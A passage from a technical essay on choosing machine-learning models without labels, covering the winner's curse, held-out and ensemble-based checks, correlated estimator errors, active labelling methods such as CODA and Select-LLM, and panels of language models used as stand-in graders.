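On average, B's score for the winner equals the winner's accuracy, so it is lower than the best configuration's accuracy by the average regret. Van Hasselt proves that the split estimate never exceeds the best option's value on average, and calls the shortfall a bias because the best option's value is the target. A developer who will use the winner needs to know the winner's accuracy, and B's score is an unbiased estimate of it.

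In one of van Hasselt's simulations, 1,000 advertisements all have a click rate of 50% and get 100 visitors each. The highest observed click rate is more than 15 points too high, while the split estimate is right on average. In another simulation, 30 advertisements have click rates between 2% and 5% and get 10,000 visitors each. There the split estimate is too low by more than the highest observed rate is too high, because the click rates are close enough that the analyst can pick the wrong advertisement.

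The check therefore corrects the optimism in the winner's estimated accuracy but doesn't reduce regret. In the earlier example with 100 configurations, the winner's estimated accuracy is 7.1 points above the pool mean, and its true accuracy is 3.5 points above it. An ideal B would give 3.5 on average, but the developer would still have the same model, with 1.5 points of regret.

### New inputs or a different estimator

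The simplest B is score A recomputed on fresh unlabelled inputs. This removes the effect of which inputs happened to be in the first sample, but leaves any configuration-specific error $c_i$ unchanged.

A different estimator can also remove errors specific to A. For example, if the developer chose a constant model for its confidence, its agreement with a mostly correct outside reference would reveal the collapse, but its consistency would not.

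| Check on the winner | Removes luck in the inputs | Removes errors peculiar to A | Removes errors common to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A on fresh inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Score B on the same inputs | Partly | Yes | No |
| Score B on fresh inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| True labels on fresh inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer concerned only about luck in the inputs doesn't have to set any aside. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (Guan, 2018) compares halves of the validation data, much as Chang and colleagues do. The winner's average drop in performance from the half used to choose it to the other half estimates how much choosing on half the data inflates the winner's score. Dividing that drop by $\sqrt{2}$ estimates the inflation from choosing on all the data, where the noise is smaller by that factor.

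Suppose 100 configurations are equally accurate and sampling noise has a standard deviation of 2 points on the full set. On each half it is 2.8 points, so the half-set winners drop by 7.1 points on average. The correction is 5.0 points, which matches the true optimism. Guan's proof concerns validation errors computed with labels and assumes that each model is either nearly tied with the best or clearly worse. With a label-free score, $c_i$ is the same on both halves, so the correction would not remove it.

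### How much optimism remains

How much a different estimator helps depends on how closely its errors follow A's. Suppose that for each configuration the two errors are jointly normal with mean zero, equal variance and correlation $r$, and that both are independent of accuracy and of the other configurations' errors. The expected value of B's error given A's is then

$$E[e^B_i \mid e^A_i] = r\,e^A_i$$

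The developer selects by $S^A_i = A_i + e^A_i$, so B's error affects the choice only through its correlation with A's. The same relation therefore holds for the winner:

$$E[e^B_w] = r\,E[e^A_w]$$

B's expected optimism is $r$ times A's. In the example where A overstates the winner's accuracy by 3.5 points, a correlation of 0.6 means that B is still expected to overstate it by about 2.1 points. Using B's score instead of A's therefore removes only about 1.4 points of the error.

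The developer can see the drop of 1.4 points but can't tell how much optimism remains. The same drop would occur if A's optimism were 1.4 points and the errors were uncorrelated, in which case B would be right on average. If the two scores match, A may have had no optimism, or B may have the same errors as A. The developer could estimate $r$ on an older task with labels, but $r$ might differ on the new one.

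If the variances differ, the factor becomes $r\sigma_B/\sigma_A$, where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two errors. With $r = 0.6$ and $\sigma_B = 2\sigma_A$, the factor is 1.2. B would then overstate the winner's accuracy by more than A does, even though B was not used to choose the winner. Any overconfidence in B across the whole pool adds to this.

The rule also doesn't cover collapse, where the errors depend on accuracy. Entropy and consistency might have a low error correlation among models that haven't collapsed and still both give a perfect score to a model that always makes the same prediction.

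### Refugee matching with no possible gain

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large a shared error can be outside machine-learning model selection. They simulated the assignment of refugees to American cities. Bansak and colleagues (2018) and Ahani and colleagues (2021) had trained models to predict whether a refugee would find work in each location, then assigned refugees to maximise predicted employment. The same models predicted that employment would rise by 22% to 75%.

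Bastani and colleagues built a simulation in which no assignment could do better than a random one. Refugee $i$ in location $t$ finds work with probability $\tfrac12 f_X(i) + \tfrac12 f_L(t)$, where $f_X$ depends only on the refugee and $f_L$ only on the location. If location $t$ has $c_t$ places and every place is full, expected employment is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i f_X(i) + \tfrac12\sum_t c_t f_L(t)$$

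This total doesn't depend on who goes where. If two refugees swap cities, one gains exactly as much as the other loses.

They trained three types of model: LASSO (a regression that sets many coefficients to zero), random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Each model was trained on 33,000 simulated refugees and used to assign 1,000 new simulated refugees to 43 locations. They evaluated each assignment in three ways.

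| Evaluation | What was separate from the choice | Estimated gain (true gain: zero) |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose the assignment | Nothing | Positive for all three types, around 60% for boosted trees |
| Models refitted on resampled training data | The fitted model, but not the data | At least as large as before for LASSO, smaller but still large for boosted trees, mostly gone for random forests |
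| Observed outcomes of the new refugees | The outcomes | Right on average, but too noisy to be useful |

The gain of around 60% thus comes from an evaluation with nothing held out. Maximising predicted employment favours the refugee-location pairs for which the model's predictions are too high, and the evaluation uses those same predictions.

The refitted models are a partial holdout because their training sets are random resamples of the original 33,000 records and repeat some of the same chance patterns. Bastani and colleagues believe that LASSO did worst here because its form doesn't suit the simulated data, so every refitted version makes the same mistakes. They warn against ranking the model types by these results, since other versions of the simulation gave larger errors for LASSO and the forests.

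The third evaluation uses only refugees whose random historical location matches the proposed one and weights each by how unlikely that location was. If the 43 locations were equally common, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would match, which explains the noise.

The simulation did not test a second model trained on entirely separate data. Bastani and colleagues analyze that case in theory and give two examples in which separate data doesn't help. In the first, the outcome rises steadily with the amount of a treatment, peaks just below the maximum amount and then drops to zero. A straight line fits almost all of this range well, so an analyst using it picks the maximum. If the peak is at 98% of the maximum, the line predicts 99% of the best possible outcome there, but the true outcome is zero. A second analyst with unlimited separate data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction.

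In the second example, the model has the right form. Almost all past refugees went to location B, and the outcome is $b$ times a personal trait $x$ wherever they go. It is impossible to tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, so ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then wrongly predicts that people with a high $x$ do better in B and people with a low $x$ do better in A. The imaginary gain is about $0.2b$, and a model trained on separate data gives nearly the same estimate because it splits the effect in the same way.

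In both examples the two models' errors have a correlation near 1, although their data are independent. A label-free check can fail in the same way if B has the same blind spot as A, however many new inputs the developer collects. The results show that this kind of evaluation can indicate a large gain when there is none, not that the original refugee policies were ineffective. This kind of evaluation is also common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from optimised decisions, and 53 of them used a model to evaluate those gains. Only four of those 53 used separate samples for choosing and evaluating.

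### Rejecting a winner and choosing again

The check can reduce regret if the developer is willing to reject the winner. Suppose again that 1% of configurations collapse and that every collapsed one outranks the healthy ones on score A. The developer goes down the ranking and keeps the first configuration that passes a check with score B. Assume that healthy configurations always pass and that each collapsed one has a 95% chance of failing, independently of the others.

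| Configurations | Chance of a collapsed winner without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39% |

With 100 configurations, the expected accuracy of the chosen model rises from 36% to about 77%. With 1,000, the developer has to check about ten collapsed models before reaching a healthy one. The check may fail to catch any one of them, so the search starts to select for models whose accuracy both scores overestimate.

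Score B is no longer held out once it has helped decide which model to keep. This can happen gradually over a project. A developer checks the winner with B, is disappointed, changes the learning rates, and checks the next winner. Suppose ten successive winners are equally accurate, and B's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer keeps the winner with the highest B score, that score overstates the model's accuracy by about 3.1 points on average. The developer would need a third estimator to check the final model.

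*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to use the same held-out data many times. Each time an analyst asks for a result, the algorithm compares its value on the training data with its value on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training value. Otherwise the analyst sees the holdout value with random noise added, which the algorithm allows only a limited number of times. This makes it hard to fit later choices to the peculiarities of the holdout.

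The guarantee assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from the population of interest and that the analyst learns about them only through the algorithm. It also covers only the quantity the analyst asks for, which for a label-free score is $A_i + c_i$ rather than the accuracy $A_i$. For example, the algorithm could repeatedly and correctly report that a collapsed model has a mean confidence of 100%.

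### A small labelled audit

If someone can label even a few randomly chosen examples, the developer can use them to check the winner's accuracy. This audit shares no errors with a label-free score except those due to chance in which inputs were sampled, and using new examples removes those. Its main weakness is that an estimate from so few labels is noisy.

With 100 labels, the standard error is 4 to 5 points. That is small enough to detect collapse, as in test-time adaptation, but ordinary optimism is harder to detect. The 3.5-point gap in the earlier example is smaller than this standard error, and it would take about 550 labels to bring the standard error down to half the gap.

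Ranking models with similar accuracy takes even more labels. Suppose two models differ by 2 points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. With 100 labels, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the worse model will often look better. The developer would need about 1,000 labels to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

If the developer uses the same 100 labels to choose a model and to report its accuracy, the winner's curse returns. For 100 configurations that are all 60% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.75, the highest measured accuracy would be about 6 points too high on average. The developer could choose with 50 labels and audit with the other 50, but the audit's standard error would rise to about 7 points. Choosing with a label-free score leaves all 100 labels for the audit, but the developer then gets whichever model ranks highest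 on that score.

### Choosing which examples to label

As with weak-to-strong students, the most useful labels for comparing models are those on questions where the models disagree. Active model selection therefore labels the questions most likely to distinguish the leading candidates.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, do this for classifiers with a method called CODA. For each model, it estimates how often the model assigns each true class to each possible answer. The first estimates come from the models' consensus, before there are any labels. CODA then repeats three steps:

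1. Calculate the probability that each model is the most accurate.
2. Ask a person to label the example expected to reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most.
3. Update the estimates for every model with the new label.

In tests on 26 tasks with more than 3,500 models in total, CODA found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the cases, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. It reportedly cut the labels needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous leading method.

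CODA had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the 26 tasks, but it did worse than random labelling on four. Its worst result was on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where its regret was six times that of random labelling. After about 70 labels, it selected a model that always gives the same answer. Kay and colleagues attribute this to CODA's estimate of the class balance, which was more even than the true balance. A method that relies partly on consensus can therefore select a collapsed model even when it has labels.

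Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend the approach to language models that answer in free text. Their method, Select-LLM, needs only the models' answers and a measure $s$ of how similar two answers are. With $P_j$ for the current probability that model $j$ is the best and $f_j(q)$ for its answer to question $q$, the next question to label is the one that minimises

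$$\sum_j\sum_k P_j P_k\, s\big(f_j(q), f_k(q)\big)$$

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of being the best. The sum is 1 for a question where they give identical answers and 0.5 for one where their answers have nothing in common, so the method picks the second question. After a person supplies the reference answer, models whose answers are similar to it become more likely to be the best.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM with 156 models on 23 datasets, using pools of 200 to 1,000 questions. It needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to identify the best model. When any model within 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the best score was acceptable, Select-LLM needed fewer labels in 68 of 69 comparisons.

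Stopping early can still be risky. Durmazkeser and colleagues report that when Select-LLM had reached the point of finding the best model in 70% of runs on GSM8K, its choice in the worst 5% of runs scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.4% for random labelling. By the point where it succeeded in 80% of runs, Select-LLM's gap had fallen to 2.2%. The method also needs reliable reference answers, so it doesn't help when people can't judge the task.

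Both methods use labels to reduce regret, but those labels come mostly from contested questions, so they give a poor estimate of the winner's accuracy. If all candidates are right on 70% of questions and the winner is right on 60% of the rest, its accuracy is 88%, but it would score only 60% on contested questions alone. Reweighting the examples can correct for this, though Kay and colleagues note that the resulting estimates vary a lot when there are few labels. A developer who wants to report the winner's accuracy should keep some randomly chosen examples out of the active search and label them only after choosing the winner.

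## Combining several estimators

A held-out estimator checks the selected configuration, but the selection still depends on a single score. A developer can instead base the selection on several estimators, hoping that their errors offset one another. The simplest method is to average their scores. A stricter method uses the lowest score each configuration receives, so a low score from any one estimator can rule it out. A third method averages the predictions of all the models in the pool and uses the result in place of true labels.

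### What averaging removes

Suppose each of $m$ estimators has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have errors with correlation $r$ on the same configuration. The variance of the average error is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, divided by $m^2$:

$$\text{var}(\bar e) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

Adding estimators shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below $r\sigma^2$. The table shows this for the earlier example, in which accuracies and errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points and the developer chooses among 100 configurations.

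| Estimators averaged | Optimism, $r = 0$ | Regret, $r = 0$ | Optimism, $r = 0.6$ | Regret, $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Averaging several estimators reduces optimism and also regret, which a held-out check alone cannot reduce. But if the estimators' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging any number of them reduces variance no more than averaging $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, independent ones.

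An equal-weight average can also be worse than its best member. If two independent estimators have errors with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points, the error of their average has a variance of 10, while that of the better estimator alone has a variance of 4. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce the variance to 3.6, but the developer needs labels to learn the error variances that determine these weights.

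One option is to use older, labelled tasks to fit a regression that predicts accuracy from several label-free scores, then reuse its weights on the new task. The seven-signal combination in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* also needed labels, as did the selectors that Jhawar and Wang tested. The weights can mislead if the new task has failures that the old ones lacked. For example, if no model collapsed on the older tasks, confidence may have tracked accuracy well there and received a large weight.

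Scores such as entropy and BNM are not on the scale of accuracy, so a developer may prefer to average ranks. Ranks limit the influence of one very high score, but they discard the margins, so a lead of a tenth of a point can count as much as a lead of ten points. Suppose a collapsed model ranks first of 100 on three scores and last on a fourth. Its average rank is about 26, and four or five healthy models would have a better average rank even if their ranks on the four scores were unrelated. In a pool of two, however, a collapsed model that ranked first on three scores and last on the fourth would be selected.

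### Giving each estimator a veto

Averaging can also weaken a warning from one estimator. The table uses invented figures to compare an ordinary model with one that always answers "class 3", on a task with ten equally common classes. Versions of the constant model trained with other random seeds also always answer "class 3".

| | Ordinary model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 75 | 100 |
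| Consistency | 80 | 100 |
| Agreement between seeds | 78 | 100 |
| Agreement with an outside reference | 75 | 10 |
| Average of all four | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Lowest of the first three | 75 | 100 |
| Lowest of all four | 75 | 10 |
| True accuracy | 80 | 10 |

The constant model ranks first by half a point when the four scores are averaged, even though its outside-reference score is low. Ranking models by their lowest score rules it out. Without the outside reference, the constant model ranks first by this method too, because confidence, consistency and seed agreement all overrate it. Taking the minimum therefore works only if at least one estimator fails on different models from the rest.

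When no model has collapsed, choosing by the minimum of the estimates gives slightly more regret than choosing by their average, because its error varies more. With four independent estimators in the running example, the minimum understates a configuration's accuracy by 2.1 points on average, and its error has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the average of the four.

If the developer has no outside reference, they can check how the predictions spread over the classes. Let $\bar p_j$ be the average probability that a model gives class $j$ over all $N$ inputs. The spread is the entropy of these averages,

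$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{C} \bar p_j \log \bar p_j$$

which is zero for the constant model and $\log C$ for a model that uses all $C$ classes equally. Spread works better as a veto than as part of an average, since a model that guesses at random has the highest possible spread.

The check works poorly when the true classes are unbalanced. If 90% of the inputs in a two-class task belong to one class, a perfect and confident model has only 47% of the maximum spread. A threshold at half the maximum would reject that model and keep one that splits its answers evenly. A lower threshold would keep the perfect model but miss partial collapses.

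Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, provide evidence on both sides. They compared nine selection methods, usually over seven candidate values of a hyperparameter, and counted how often each method picked the least accurate model. A random pick would do so about one time in seven. One method, InfoMax, scores a model by the entropy of its average prediction, $H(\bar p)$, minus the mean entropy of its individual predictions. It therefore favors low entropy in individual predictions, as selection by entropy does, but also rewards models that spread their predictions across classes.

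| Tasks | Entropy picked the worst model | InfoMax picked the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Source and target have the same classes | 15 of 131 | 9 of 131 |
| Some source classes are missing from the target | 7 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| No source data during adaptation | 16 of 17 | 16 of 17 |

Rewarding spread helped when the classes matched and hurt when some were missing, consistent with the unbalanced example. In the last row, most of the models came from SHOT, which trains models to make confident and varied predictions. The selector therefore overlaps with the training objective again, which probably explains why both scores did far worse than chance.

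A student that copies a balanced weak supervisor would pass every check here except, perhaps, agreement with an outside reference.

### Using the ensemble's predictions as labels

Hu and colleagues' own method, ensemble-based validation (EnsV), selects models by agreement. For each target input, it averages all the candidate models' probabilities and uses the most probable class as a stand-in label. The developer then keeps the candidate that matches these labels most often. Chang and colleagues' checkpoint agreement works similarly but counts answers instead of averaging probabilities.

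EnsV aims to avoid the worst model in the pool rather than to find the best. Its theoretical support is a short inequality. With $p_{i,y}$ for the probability that model $i$ gives to the right class $y$,

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{i,y}\right) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(-\log p_{i,y}\right)$$

because the function $-\log$ is convex. The left side is the ensemble's loss and the right side is the average loss of its members, which can't exceed the loss of the worst one. Hu and colleagues call their method certified to avoid the worst choice on this basis. But the inequality concerns the ensemble's loss, and the developer keeps a single model.

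The guarantee can hold even when the developer selects the worse model. Suppose the pool contains only an ordinary model and one that gives class 3 a probability of 1 on every input. The average probability of class 3 is then at least 50%, and no other class can exceed that, so all the stand-in labels are class 3 and the developer keeps the constant model. Hu and colleagues write that EnsV may struggle when the pool has one good and one poor model, when most of its models are poor, or when its models are nearly equal.

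Larger pools are much safer if collapse is rare. Suppose that in a ten-class task every healthy model gives 75% probability to the same answer and divides the rest evenly among the other classes. The stand-in label changes to class 3 only when about 42% of the pool has collapsed to that class. If one configuration in a hundred collapses, trying more of them doesn't make a collapsed winner almost certain, as it does with selection by confidence. The protection could fail if enough configurations collapsed to the same answers, as might happen in a pool like TENT's on the long CIFAR100-C sequence, where at least half collapsed.

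EnsV never picked the worst model in the 172 tasks tested. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over adaptation methods.

| Benchmark | Worst candidate | Entropy | EnsV | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 60.26 | 68.63 | 70.36 | 70.72 |
| Office-31 | 76.50 | 83.53 | 84.76 | 85.34 |
| VisDA | 58.36 | 72.17 | 76.73 | 78.54 |
| DomainNet-126 | 59.43 | 64.55 | 67.73 | 68.29 |
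| Office-Home, some classes missing | 57.55 | 62.82 | 69.19 | 70.93 |

The average regret is below two points on every benchmark. But EnsV can avoid the worst model and still pick a poor one. In a harder setting, where the target also contained classes that the source lacked, Hu and colleagues measured success with a score that balances known and unknown classes. For the shift from art to clipart, EnsV picked a model that scored 38.40, while the best scored 67.00 and the worst 1.00.

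CODA, which Kay and colleagues designed for choosing which examples to label, can also select a model without any labels. It builds stand-in labels by summing the models' probabilities, as EnsV does, but then estimates each model's accuracy class by class. It blends these estimates with a fixed starting assumption of 50% accuracy per class and picks the model with the highest probability of being the best.

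Kay and colleagues report regrets for 12 DomainNet126 tasks with 200 checkpoints each. These average 1.1 points for CODA, 2.0 for EnsV, 2.4 for source accuracy, 4.4 for entropy and 17.5 for DEV. CODA and EnsV, which use the whole pool of models, beat the methods that score each model separately, although EnsV only narrowly beats source accuracy.

Kay and colleagues say that CODA matches or beats earlier label-free methods on 20 of their 26 tasks. By their figures, this count leaves source accuracy out of the comparison, and including it lowers the count to 17. On ten of the tasks, the models gave answers without probabilities, so they could compare CODA only with EnsV. The two methods had the same regret on nine of those ten.

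On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images, CODA had a regret of 11.3 points and EnsV 13.1, compared with 4.3 for source accuracy. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, both consensus methods had a regret of 14.8 points. Shared errors could explain these losses, though Kay and colleagues don't test this. On CoLA, CODA's regret was 5.0 points with no labels. It later chose a model that gives only one answer, and its regret after 100 labels was 56.0 points.

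### Which errors in stand-in labels matter

Stand-in labels can be wrong quite often without spoiling the choice, provided that the errors are random. Let $f$ be a candidate's prediction for an input, $f^*$ the true value and $\tilde y$ the stand-in label. The candidate's measured squared error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum (f-\tilde y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum (f-f^*)^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{N}\sum (f-f^*)(\tilde y-f^*) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum (\tilde y-f^*)^2$$

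The first term is the candidate's true error. The last term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the ranking. In the middle term, random errors in the labels average out over many inputs, but systematic errors remain and lower the measured error of any candidate that is wrong in the same direction.

For example, suppose the stand-in labels in a two-class task are wrong on 20% of inputs. If the errors are random, a candidate with 70% accuracy matches 62% of the labels and one with 80% accuracy matches 68%, so the ranking is right. If the errors are systematic, and the first candidate makes all the same errors while the second makes none, the first matches 90% of the labels and the second 60%, so the ranking is reversed.

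*Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023) proved a decomposition of this kind for choosing among regression models using labels supplied by another model (pseudo-labels). *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) extends the approach to a wider family that includes classification models. It bounds the selected model's error in terms of the error of the oracle's choice and an added term for the error in the pseudo-labels. Even a moderate bias can outweigh the variance in that term, so it is better to fit the labelling model with little regularisation and accept noisier labels. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports that scores based on pseudo-labels reliably tracked the true error, both in choosing the regularisation of kernel models and in fine-tuning deep networks.

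This result favours ensembles whose members make unrelated mistakes. Averaging many similar models reduces the variance of the stand-in labels but not their shared bias, which matters more.

### Aggregating the models instead of choosing one

A developer who has already trained a pool of models can also avoid choosing between them. If one regression model always predicts 1 too high and another 1 too low, their average is exactly right, while the best single model is off by 1. Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, look for the best weighted sum of the models,

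$$f(x) = \sum_{i} c_i f_i(x)$$

The method fits the weights $c_i$ by least squares on labelled source examples, reweighted to resemble the target as in DEV. It uses the fitted weights to combine the models instead of ranking them.

Dinu and colleagues prove that, as the samples grow, the combined model's error beyond the unavoidable minimum is at most twice that of the best possible weighted sum. This bound allows the combined model to be worse than the best single model. For example, if the best sum has an excess error of 3 and the best single model has 5, the combined model could have an excess error of 6. The proof assumes that each input has the same label probabilities in source and target, and it does not account for error in estimating how common each kind of input is.

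The weighted sum beat DEV and an older form of reweighted validation on all seven datasets, which included images, product reviews and recordings of brain activity. Dinu and colleagues also tried four simpler ways of combining models, including majority voting and averaging the models' confidences. Each simple method beat both validation methods on at least five datasets, and the weighted sum beat each simple method on at least five. Most of the benefit may therefore come from combining the models at all. However, the developer has to run every model in the pool on each new input, and still doesn't know how accurate the combination is.

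### A panel of other models as the reward

A consensus can also supply the reward for training. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses a panel of independently trained language models. Each model answers a question once without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer becomes the stand-in label.

Different models make less similar mistakes than repeated samples from one model. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. These correlations describe which questions the models get wrong, so they can't be used directly in the formula for averaging estimators. But they suggest a similar limit, because errors are far from independent even in the most varied panel.

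In the training experiment, a model attempted each of 6,000 school-level maths problems eight times. For each problem, Liu kept up to two attempts that matched a target answer, then fine-tuned the model on them. The target was either the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models or the true answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points.

| Target answer | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, GSM8K |
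|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Panel consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, the panel gave the smaller model most of the gain that true answers did, and three times the gain that the model's own majority did. For the larger model, the two label-free targets produced nearly equal gains. Liu writes that the panel matched or beat the larger model's own majority on every benchmark, but in his figures the panel is slightly behind on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (2.7 points against 3.3).

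Liu ran each condition only once, so these differences are uncertain. The 3-point advantage for the smaller model is 15 questions out of 500. If the two trained versions differ in correctness on one question in five, the standard error of that advantage is 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The larger model's GSM8K results also look noisy, since both label-free targets beat the true answers there.

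Liu attributes the panel's advantage to its less correlated errors. The panel may instead have done better because it was stronger at maths than the 1.5B model, since all three members were larger and two specialised in mathematics. That would also explain why the advantage mostly disappeared for the 7B model. In a separate test with members of matched accuracy, four different models beat one model sampled four times by 12.5 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the gains with panels of two to four ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

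The experiment also doesn't show whether a panel would prevent the collapse seen in long majority-vote training, because Liu selected the training answers once instead of updating the reward as the model changed. Because the answers were fixed, a model that answered 0 to everything would get little reward, but a model could still learn the panel's shared mistakes.

How often models share a mistake depends on the subject. When all four models in Liu's main panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of all MATH-500 questions, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Liu examined the six GPQA cases and found that two were grading errors. In the other four, the models had made the same mistake for the same reason, such as giving a quantity of heat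 per mole when the expected answer was per gram.
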